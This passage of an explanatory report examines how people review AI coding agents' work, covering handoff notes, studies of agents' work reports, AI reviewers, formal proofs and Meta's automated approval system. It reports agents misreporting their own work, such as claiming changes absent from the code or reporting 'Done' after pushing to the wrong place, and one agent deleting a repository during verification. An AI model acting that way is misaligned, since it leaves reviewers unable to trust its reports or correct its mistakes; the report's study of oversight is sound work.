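> Fix gift card tax. The checkout applied incorrect tax to gift cards. This change fixes the tax calculation, refactors the checkout helper for clarity and adds comprehensive tests. All tests pass and the change is ready to merge.

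This reads well, and all of it may be true. The programmer, Dana, could replace it with this:

> **Purpose:** This change stops charging sales tax when a customer buys a gift card. Customers pay the tax when they spend the card.  
> **Decisions:** Cards sold before 2024 keep the old rule because their buyers already paid the tax. I left that code alone. Converting the old cards would have meant changing 3,000 customer records.  
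> **Assumptions:** I assumed every card has a sale date. The code treats a card without one as new, and nobody has confirmed that this is right.  
> **Evidence:** I ran the 16 checkout tests on the submitted version, and all passed. An order for a $50 card and three $4.95 items carries $1.19 in tax. An order paid with a 2022 card carries none.  
> **Not checked:** I haven't checked refunds or the live payment service. The tests use a simulated payment service.  
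> **Who understands it:** I (Dana) read all 38 changed lines and understand them.  
> **How I made it:** The agent wrote the code and most of the tests. I wrote the 2022 card test by hand.

| Reviewer's question | With the agent's note | With Dana's note |
|---|---|---|
| Which tax was wrong? | Look up the original request | The tax on buying a card |
| What happens to older cards? | Ask Dana or read the old code | They keep the old rule |
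| What needs the closest look? | Read everything | Cards without a sale date |
| Do the tests cover this problem? | Open the tests and see | Yes, with two examples |
| Do refunds still work? | Assume so, or try one | Nobody has checked |
| Who can answer questions? | Dana, perhaps | Dana |
| Could the code and tests share a mistake? | No way to tell | Less likely for old cards, since Dana wrote that test |

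When nobody mentioned the older cards, review and rework took 50 minutes. If Dana spends 10 minutes on the note and the reviewer approves the fix in one 25-minute round, the total falls to 35 minutes. Part of the time is saved because writing the note is likely to remind Dana of the older cards. For a spelling correction, a one-line note is enough.

For the Polish report, the analyst could write that the market-size figures count installations and come from the statistics office, that the growth forecast comes from a vendor and has no second source, and that they haven't read the chapter on competitors. The manager then knows to start with the forecast and that chapter.

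### How accurate agents' own accounts are

Many authors will submit the agent's draft with few changes, so it matters whether the draft is true.

Agents' descriptions usually match the subject of the code change. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were slightly closer in meaning to the code changes than people's were on two measures (0.94 against 0.93, and 0.83 against 0.78). Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described single commits better than people did but summarised whole pull requests slightly worse. These scores mostly reflect subject matter, though, so a description that falsely claims refunds now work could still score well if the code is about refunds.

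*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 agent pull requests for serious mismatches between description and code. Its scoring rule flagged 1.7% of the descriptions, but missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. Of 432 descriptions that people judged wholly or partly wrong, 45% claimed a change that wasn't in the code, which was the most common fault.

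Developers merged 28% of the flagged pull requests and 80% of the others. Merged pull requests took 56 hours on average if they were flagged and 16 if they were not, a difference Gong and colleagues describe as about 40 hours wasted per pull request. But this is elapsed time, and people may not have been working on the pull request for most of it. More than half of the flagged pull requests came from one agent, GitHub Copilot, and developers merged only 8 of its 234 flagged pull requests. Without Copilot, the study's figures give merge rates of 62% for flagged pull requests and about 82% for the others, a much smaller gap.

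A description can match the code and still be wrong about what the code achieves. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports that agents gave developers in real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 13% had three or more such claims. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to log them, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

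Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong place, so the pull request hadn't changed. Another tested a plugin's startup with a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting that the simulated test passed and that startup in the real program still needs to be checked.

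Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded time (median 5.6). The recorded time includes waiting for the agent but excludes the user's pauses between messages, so it doesn't measure review effort.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. Objections became less frequent over time, but the share that involved inaccurate reports grew. Developers only object to errors they notice, so there were probably more inaccurate reports than the study counted.

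Software can catch many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the session's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were right. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were right. The researchers scored these results against their own judgments, which they warn may share errors with the detector. An author could run a check like this before submitting if the team keeps the session records.

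There is little evidence that better descriptions speed up review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents and found that more structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and earlier completion. Codex, the only agent that used many headings and lists, also had the highest merge rate, at 83%. But half of its completed pull requests were open for little more than a minute, too short for anyone to have read much. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 70% of agents' commit messages explained both what changed and why. Pull requests with better messages didn't consistently have higher acceptance rates or close sooner. Both studies measured latency, so they could have missed a fall in review effort.

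### Fuller descriptions, harder reviews

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed reviewers at a large software company. They don't name the company, but all four worked at Microsoft and refer to "our company". They interviewed 24 developers, most with very heavy review loads, and used the interviews to design an anonymous survey. In July and August 2026, they emailed it to 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented in the company's code repositories. They analysed 2,590 responses, a response rate of 9%.

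Only part of the sample answered questions about how reviewing had changed. The researchers split the survey to keep it short, and they asked for comparisons only from people who had worked before AI tools arrived. Between 242 and 317 people answered each question in this table. The remaining respondents to each question saw no change.

| Reviewer's experience | More often than before AI | Less often |
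|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
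| The author's reasoning was missing | 31% | 33% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Those who used AI to help them review didn't report less difficulty. More than half felt more mentally drained by reviewing than before, and most said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring. One interviewee said they had tried to coach an author's agent through a series of comments, but it still couldn't make the change properly.

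Descriptions that lacked context became less common, yet reviewers spent more time on poorly explained changes and encountered more authors who couldn't justify them. One interviewee suggested that AI may simply have increased the number of pull requests with any description. The standard was already low before agents, as only 26% of the 911 developers in a 2016 Microsoft study cited by Engineering Enablement said they always described their changes in detail. Agents now write descriptions that developers would have left out, but interviewees complained that the text often didn't explain why the author wanted the change.

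An author also no longer has to understand a change to submit it with a good description. One interviewee asked authors why they chose an approach and was told that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. When people wrote their own descriptions, a clear explanation was a fairly good sign that the author could answer questions. Larger changes may also account for some of the extra time, since a long change takes work to understand even with a good description. The survey can't separate these explanations, and the even split on missing reasoning doesn't clearly fit any of them.

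Survey respondents also marked the remedies they had used or seen others use, then picked the two most helpful of those. The table shows seven of the fourteen remedies listed.

| Remedy | Used it or saw it used | Ranked it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work before submitting | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
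| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
| Explain how the author made the change and how well they understand it | 18% | 10% |
| Hold training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

Author self-review and context on intent ranked highest, which supports the purpose and decisions parts of Dana's note. But they are also among the most widely used remedies, and respondents could vote only for remedies they had seen. Training sessions reached only 12% of respondents, but most of those respondents ranked training in their top two. Relative to use, training did better than self-review, though respondents who had seen few remedies also had fewer to choose from.

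Newman and colleagues caution that remedies reported as helpful haven't been shown to work. Nobody timed reviews or counted missed bugs with and without each remedy. Self-review also takes the author's time, which reviewers may overlook when rating it. It could still reduce the total time spent, because an author who has read the change can answer questions without going back to the agent.

Interviewees disagreed about how useful it is to know that AI wrote a change. One said it made them ask whether the change was the right one at all, while another didn't find such disclosures useful. Some thought it was hard to label how much of a change AI had written. Dana's statement that she read all 38 lines is probably more useful than a percentage.

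### When reviewers can see every step

A reviewer could read the full log of what the agent did instead of relying on a note. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, with three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a tool in which an agent browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots. Its tasks are more like the Polish report than like programming.

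In the opening study, participants could watch the agent, interrupt it and read its log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log. Participants found the logs wordy and repetitive, especially when they came back to a task after doing something else.

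The researchers then tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect task difficulty. The list also took the longest to review, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

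For the final study, the researchers connected the list to the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a question mark if its status was unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the plain log, and half the answers were wrong.

Participants who spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the plain log. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgments out of 48. The study's averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new display and 3.6 with the plain log. With so few participants, these figures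 are uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance.

The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. A display like this makes the agent's account easier to read but no more accurate. The researchers prepared this one by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

A handoff note could have the same effect. A reviewer may trust Dana's note because its seven completed headings make it look careful, even if an agent filled in every line. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 9% said an explanation would usually be enough for them to approve an AI pull request. But reviewers may rely on presentation without realizing it, as the people who accepted wrong answers in Magentic-UI probably did.

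Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI result that a person could have caught. In the earlier three-hour example, missing a few more failures in every hundred cancelled the time saved by a quicker check.

The note can at least point the reviewer to the doubtful parts. Participants liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. Dana could put the missing sale dates and the untested refunds at the top, where a hurried reviewer will see them. Each claim of success could link to the test output behind it, and the reviewer could open one or two links at random. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also suggest features that make people stop and think before accepting an answer, but didn't test any.

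### What hospitals found

Hospitals have been testing structured handoffs for much longer. I-PASS is a standard format for the conversation at the end of a doctor's shift, when another doctor takes over patients they may never have met. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* lists its five parts as illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and synthesis by receiver. Situational awareness includes plans for what might go wrong. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

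Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programs for doctors in the United States and Canada. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm to a patient) by 30%. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* puts the fall in errors at 26% and gives starting rates of 24 errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions. That works out to about six fewer errors and one fewer preventable adverse event per 100 admissions.

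The programs also received training and an electronic handoff tool, so the gains can't be attributed to the format alone. A before-and-after comparison can also include the effects of other improvements that hospitals made at the same time.

Better handoffs don't always measurably reduce harm. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 written handoffs. Eighteen months after the I-PASS intervention, eight of the nine elements they tracked had improved, but outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections did not differ significantly. Those outcomes have many causes, so a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

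It is also hard to keep people using the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. A software team could similarly use a form that requires the author to fill in a "Not checked" field before submitting, although an agent could also fill in that field.

Agent work differs from a hospital shift in ways that limit the comparison. The outgoing doctor has examined the patient and has a professional duty to report honestly, whereas an agent may report tests it never ran. The incoming doctor may discover an error in the handoff while treating the patient, but a reviewer usually makes one decision and moves on. The I-PASS studies measured harm and the quality of communication, so they don't show whether a structured note would save a reviewer time.

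The synthesis may be the part of I-PASS most worth borrowing, because neither a pull request description nor the Magentic-UI displays required the receiver to do anything similar. Before approving Dana's fix, the reviewer could write one sentence from memory, such as "New cards no longer carry tax at purchase, and nobody has tried a refund." That takes about a minute, and Dana can correct it if it's wrong. A reviewer who only skimmed the headings will probably have to go back and read the note.

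## Dividing the checking between tests, AI reviewers and people

A good handoff note points the reviewer to the doubtful parts, but a person doesn't have to check all of them. A program can run Dana's 16 checkout tests in seconds, and an AI model can read her 38 changed lines. Jarmak recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. To do that, a team has to know what each mechanism can and can't establish.

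### Tests and code analysis

A test takes almost no effort to rerun on each new version, and its result doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its work. Jarmak describes a set of trials, covering 50 tasks and four models, in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks, according to an external check.

Ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Fuzzing avoids this limit by feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for a crash. Nobody has to supply the right answers, because a program shouldn't crash on any input. But fuzzing would not have caught the gift card bug, because a checkout that charges tax twice doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs like this, which break unwritten rules for how software should work but rarely trigger the failures that automated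 tools detect. The simplest of the four ways the researchers tried to find them with language models worked best.

Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for risky patterns, such as user input that reaches a database unchecked. Someone then has to sort the real problems from the false alarms. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites studies of open-source projects in which false alarms made up anywhere from a few percent to over 40% of warnings. If a tool raises 50 warnings and each false one takes five minutes to dismiss, dismissing them takes 100 minutes at a 40% rate and 10 minutes at a 4% rate.

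For the Polish report, a script could confirm that the tables add up and that every figure has a source. The manager would still have to find out whether the source counts heat pumps sold or installed.

### What a proof leaves to check

A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every allowed input, and a small program called a proof checker can verify each step of the proof. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

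The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. The Russian site OpenNET explains in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that software converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB makes the test program fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the proven property as the program exiting normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. During this work, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

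OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts them at a billion. Nobody has to read them, because the checker rejects any invalid step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives this as a reason to prefer proofs to human review of AI code. If a model writes an invalid proof, it has to try again.

People still have to read the statement that Claude proved, because a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it gives the right answer. A no-crash proof of the shop's checkout would have held even for the version with the gift card bug. The shop could ask for a proof that buying a gift card never adds tax, but if nobody mentioned the older cards, it might get a valid proof of an incomplete rule. Sometimes a public document states what is correct, though none exists for one shop's old gift cards. The same project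 proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard.

Someone also has to check the assumptions behind a proof. Anthropic's proofs rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, and a mistake in such a model can make a valid proof misleading. Gunton, writing on an Ethereum Foundation site, describes a project to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computation ran correctly. The project established strong security properties for parts of the system, but researchers later discovered gaps.

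Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that a mistake in the definitions, which everyone had taken as given, weakened a theorem. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool that made the proof easier for people to audit. The whole verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper it checked, and it found a real bug.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes choosing what to prove and under what assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying this, but the examples support their argument. Reading a page of properties takes far less time than reading thousands of lines of code, though it requires a person who knows what the software is for.

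### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can check things that are hard to test, such as whether a change does what the user asked for. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to an agent's work. Seven coding models attempted tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of check added to the average success rate. The ranges cover the different versions of each check.

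| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, instructed at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| The agent, reminded as it works | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The agent, sent back when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate AI reviewer | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The separate reviewer started without the agent's session history, ran its own checks and returned its findings for the agent to fix. This raised the cost by 13 to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench. Rejecting the agent's claim to have finished and making it check its own work again raised the cost by 60 to 76% on Terminal-Bench and by 48 to 56% on SWE-bench. More review rounds or reviewers added at most 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench. By the break-even rule, a gain of six points on a three-hour task saves about 11 minutes, so one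 separate review is probably worth its cost, but a fourth probably isn't.

Results vary widely around these averages. On SWE-bench, the separate reviewer raised one model's success rate by about 17 points on average and left another's unchanged. Checking can also do harm. One agent that was told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare for another test, and so failed a task it had passed without the instruction.

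The benchmarks measured whether agents solved tasks, so they don't show whether people spent less time reviewing. The evidence on reviewing time is weaker and less encouraging. In the survey of engineers and engineering leaders reported by Kerner, 38% said review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI tools, and 25% said the cycles had sped up. About three quarters said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. At Microsoft, reviewers who used AI to help them didn't report less difficulty keeping up. But AI has also increased the amount to review, so an AI reviewer could save people time and still leave them busier than before.

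A productive AI reviewer can also create its own backlog. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By May 22, 2026, outside firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%. According to Anthropic, that rate includes flaws that somebody had already reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Checking the remaining 21,119 at half an hour each would take more than 10,000 hours. Only 97 fixes had reached the projects by May 22.

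### When the reviewer makes the author's mistake

The 47% figure for organisations whose coding agents review their own code comes from the same survey, run by the media company LeadDev. The figure suits the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI review as a separate product, but it is reasonable to worry about agents reviewing their own code.

Suppose an agent gets 10% of its changes wrong and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the faulty ones, so that 2% of all changes are faulty and accepted. A second reviewer with the same catch rate would reduce that to 0.4% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's. If both miss the same faults, the figure stays at 2%.

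Agreement between two reviewers doesn't show which of these is happening. In Jarmak's example, two AI graders each pass 90 of 100 items and give the same verdict on 90. Two graders who each passed 90 items at random would still agree on about 82.

It isn't clear how much it helps to use a reviewer from another company. Zhang and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus to review the work of seven models, including two other Qwen models. If models from one family tend to miss the same errors, those two should have gained least. On SWE-bench they gained an average of 2.6 points and the others gained 6.5, but on Terminal-Bench they gained 12.6 and the others 5.7. Seven models are too few to conclude much from, and one of them accounts for most of the SWE-bench difference.

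Missing information may matter more than which company made the reviewer. If nobody wrote down the rule for older gift cards, an AI reviewer can't detect that the agent broke it, even if the two models are very different. Benchmark tasks come with a written problem and a way to grade the answer, so they probably understate this kind of failure. Giving the reviewer the original request and any later clarifications takes little effort, but those won't include a rule that someone knows and never wrote down.

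A team needs a collection of known faults to find out what its AI reviewer misses. Jarmak's example has 20 faulty items in every 1,000. A random sample of 100 would contain about two faulty items, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. A set of 40 old bugs gives a much steadier estimate.

### How Meta decides which changes need a person

Meta has gone further than most companies in letting software approve code changes, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how. In a year, changes per developer rose by 51%, with agents accounting for more than 80% of the increase. Significant lines per human-submitted change rose by 105.9%. If both figures apply to the same developers, each now produces about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands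 of changes waiting for review.

Meta's answer is a system called RADAR. A change written by software goes through these steps:

1. **Source.** Some scripts always make the same kind of edit, such as renaming a function everywhere. A person approves the script once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. Changes written by an AI model continue to the next steps.
2. **Track record.** Meta's coding agent works from "runbooks", which are prepared instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely rejected or reversed them. It also has a daily limit.
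3. **Fixed rules.** Open-source code, code that falls under financial reporting law and anything that needs extra reviews goes to a person.
4. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. For runbooks with a strong safety record, the safest 50% of changes can continue, and for most other AI sources the safest 20%. One part of the company effectively skips this step for automated changes.
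5. **AI review.** An AI reviewer reads the code. It approves the change only if every part looks safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of a bug or security problem sends the change to a person.
6. **Delay.** The change waits for a set time before it joins the main code, and a person can still reject it.

The default limit is stricter for changes that people submit, with only the safest 5% qualifying. The author must also be on a team's on-call rota for live software. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. A change that passes a further set of checks can skip that later review too. The author can always choose to wait for a person to review the change before merging.

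The gift card fix would probably not pass, because the AI reviewer has to confirm that a change doesn't touch business logic that needs human judgment. RADAR mostly takes over routine changes that somebody previously had to open and approve.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes were reversed a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These results don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do, because it selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. A fair test would send a random half of the qualifying changes to a person. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned changes at random. They add that experts went through the incidents by hand, apparently concluding that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

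With RADAR, the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed. Adams and colleagues also report that the total time from submission to closure fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring it to zero. They may mean that the other changes took three or four times as long. Both figures measure elapsed time, and the number of hours that RADAR saved reviewers is unknown.

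At one point Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. The approval rate then reached 60%, but how much the new threshold contributed is hard to tell without the earlier rate. This sort of experiment is less dangerous for Meta because it can pause RADAR for any kind of change that causes an incident, releases new code in stages and can withdraw it quickly. A company that can't do those things should set a stricter threshold.

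### Choosing a threshold

In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. These figures are enough to work out a threshold for a hypothetical company.

The company makes 1,000 changes a month, and 10 of them would each cause an incident. A review takes half an hour, and reviewers catch half the faulty changes they read. The riskiest 10% of changes contain six of the 10 faulty ones, as in Meta's example, and we assume the riskiest 50% contain nine. The last two columns add the review time to the time people spend on incidents.

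| What people review | Review time | Incidents | Total if an incident takes 40 h | Total if it takes 400 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 h | 10 | 400 h | 4,000 h |
| Riskiest 10% | 50 h | 7 | 330 h | 2,850 h |
| Riskiest 50% | 250 h | 5.5 | 470 h | 2,450 h |
| Everything | 500 h | 5 | 700 h | 2,500 h |

People should review only the riskiest tenth of the agents' work if each incident takes 40 hours to handle, and half of it if each takes 400. In the 40-hour case, reviewing everything takes more total time than reviewing nothing, even after counting the hours spent on incidents.

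The general rule is to review a change when

risk × catch rate × time an incident takes > time the review takes

If an incident takes 40 hours, a half-hour review saves time when the change has more than a 2.5% chance of causing one. At 400 hours, the threshold falls to 0.25%. The riskiest tenth of changes has an average risk of 6%, the next 40% has 0.75%, and the safest half has 0.2%. Reviewing the safest half as well would save time only if an incident took more than 500 hours.

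The calculation depends heavily on how many staff hours an incident takes up, which most companies know only roughly. It also leaves out harm to customers, because it counts only staff hours. And a rule that lets the safest half of changes skip review will still let half through if all of them become riskier, so somebody has to watch the incident rate. Spot checks can't replace that, because reading 45 of the 900 changes that skip review each month would turn up a faulty one in about one month out of five, even if the reader caught every fault.

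Small teams have no risk model, but they can sort changes by what would happen if they were wrong. Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit told Kerner that changes to payments, access permissions, database structure or interfaces that other teams rely on should go to an engineer who owns that area. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews all their changes until their record improves. Similarly, the manager at the heat pump firm could check every figure that the board's decision depends on and only skim the chapter on Polish building history.

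### Why people miss rare errors

The changes that still reach a person should be the ones where a person is most useful, but people are poor at finding errors they seldom see. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research showing that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of the errors that remain. For example, a manager probably reads a report less carefully after thirty clean ones than after one with four mistakes. In the 1980s, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in automated factories, where operators had to watch a system that usually worked and step in when it failed in an unfamiliar way.

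More accurate agents can therefore leave a team no better protected from errors. Suppose an agent produces 100 results a month, 20% are wrong and the reviewer catches 90% of those. Later, a better agent produces 1,000 results a month and only 4% are wrong, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, catches half. The share of results with a missed error is 2% in both cases, and the number of missed errors rises from 2 a month to 20.

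| | Old agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Results per month | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong results | 20 | 40 |
| Caught | 18 | 20 |
| Missed | 2 | 20 |

The agent is now five times as accurate, but 2% of its results are still wrong and accepted, and because it produces ten times as many results, ten times as many errors are missed. The team would have trouble noticing this because it only knows about the errors it caught, and that number has hardly changed. The catch rates in this example are invented. If the reviewer still caught 90% of errors, only four would get through, but Naito argues that nobody should assume the catch rate will stay that high.

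Lack of time has a similar effect. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where a promotion reduces the hours an examiner gets for each application. After promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

A risk threshold may help here. In the invented company, one in 100 changes is faulty, but among the riskiest tenth, six in 100 are. If seeing faults more often kept a reviewer of only that tenth alert enough to catch 70% of them instead of 50%, incidents would fall from 7 to 5.8 a month. Reviewing everything would result in 5, which is only slightly fewer, and take ten times as much reading time. This is a guess about what would happen in practice.

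### Paying people to stay alert

Bastani and Cachon argued in 2025 that better AI also makes it more expensive to reward people for checking carefully. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) and Yin, Su and Li's *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) both describe the argument. It starts from the fact that an employer can't see how carefully somebody checked and can only pay based on whether the result turned out right.

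Say a careful check takes half an hour, worth $50 to the reviewer, and catches every error. The employer pays a bonus R for each correct result, and the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who checks earns R − 50. One who approves everything unread earns R × (1 − p) on average, because most results are right anyway. Checking pays only if

R × p ≥ 50

so the bonus has to be at least $50/p. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, that is $250 per result. If it is wrong 1% of the time, it is $5,000, and the employer has to pay it on nearly every result.

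Yin and colleagues prove a more general version. For simple bonus schemes, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate rules based on accuracy may slow the growth, but the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks have the same problem, because most of the results they cover were already correct.

They propose that the employer plant errors in, say, 5% of the results it gives the reviewer and pay a bonus only for catching those. A $1,000 bonus then makes a $50 check worthwhile, since 5% of $1,000 is $50. The bonuses cost the employer an average of $50 per result, however accurate the AI becomes. The employer can alter correct results or reuse mistakes caught in the past. Old mistakes look more natural, but a company may not have enough of them.

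In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort. Most reviewers are salaried, and many would be embarrassed to approve nonsense, so the collapse is probably less complete than the formula implies. But promotions and praise also tend to depend on visible results, and a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing looks the same as one who didn't read.

Yin and colleagues have data labelling in mind, where a planted error does no harm. In software, somebody has to make sure that a planted bug never reaches customers. Reviewers may also resent being tricked, and they spend time on results that nobody needed. For a person who reviews 20 changes a week, a 5% rate means one planted change a week, which seems tolerable if the team has agreed to it. The team would also learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, which few teams know. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*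 describes related work by De Véricourt and Gurkan, in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are.

### Should a person review every change?

A team at StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, forbids people to write or review code. Agents do both, and the team judges the software by running it through user scenarios that it keeps separate from the code. The argument for banning human review, rather than making it optional, is that a ban forces the team to build checks that don't depend on a person reading the code. If someone will read the code anyway, the team has little reason to add missing scenarios. People also can't read code as fast as agents write it, so a team that insists on human review gives up most of the agents' speed.

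Scenarios, like tests, miss whatever nobody thought to include, while a human reviewer might have remembered the older gift cards. Naito also objects that when one AI system verifies another, somebody must verify the verifier. This objection goes too far if it rules out every imperfect check, since people are imperfect too. But it does mean that a company without human review needs another way to measure what its checks miss. By the time customers find out, it may be too late, which is a serious risk for software that controls who can get into a company's systems.

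Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used version of Linux, and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, both require human review. A large part of the argument for such a rule is that a person has to answer for software when it fails. Naito argues that someone who approves work based on an unverified AI check is certifying something nobody has reviewed. A low error rate doesn't remove the problem, because the number of failures still rises if the volume of work grows faster than the error rate falls.

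Requiring someone to approve a change doesn't ensure that they read it. Overloaded reviewers tend to approve by reflex, and the rule then leaves someone to blame without any real check. The LeadDev survey suggests that this has already begun. Of its respondents, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent and not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable for code that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, with 48% naming the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. A review requirement works better with a limit on submissions, which Naito proposes for patents, court filings and scientific papers.

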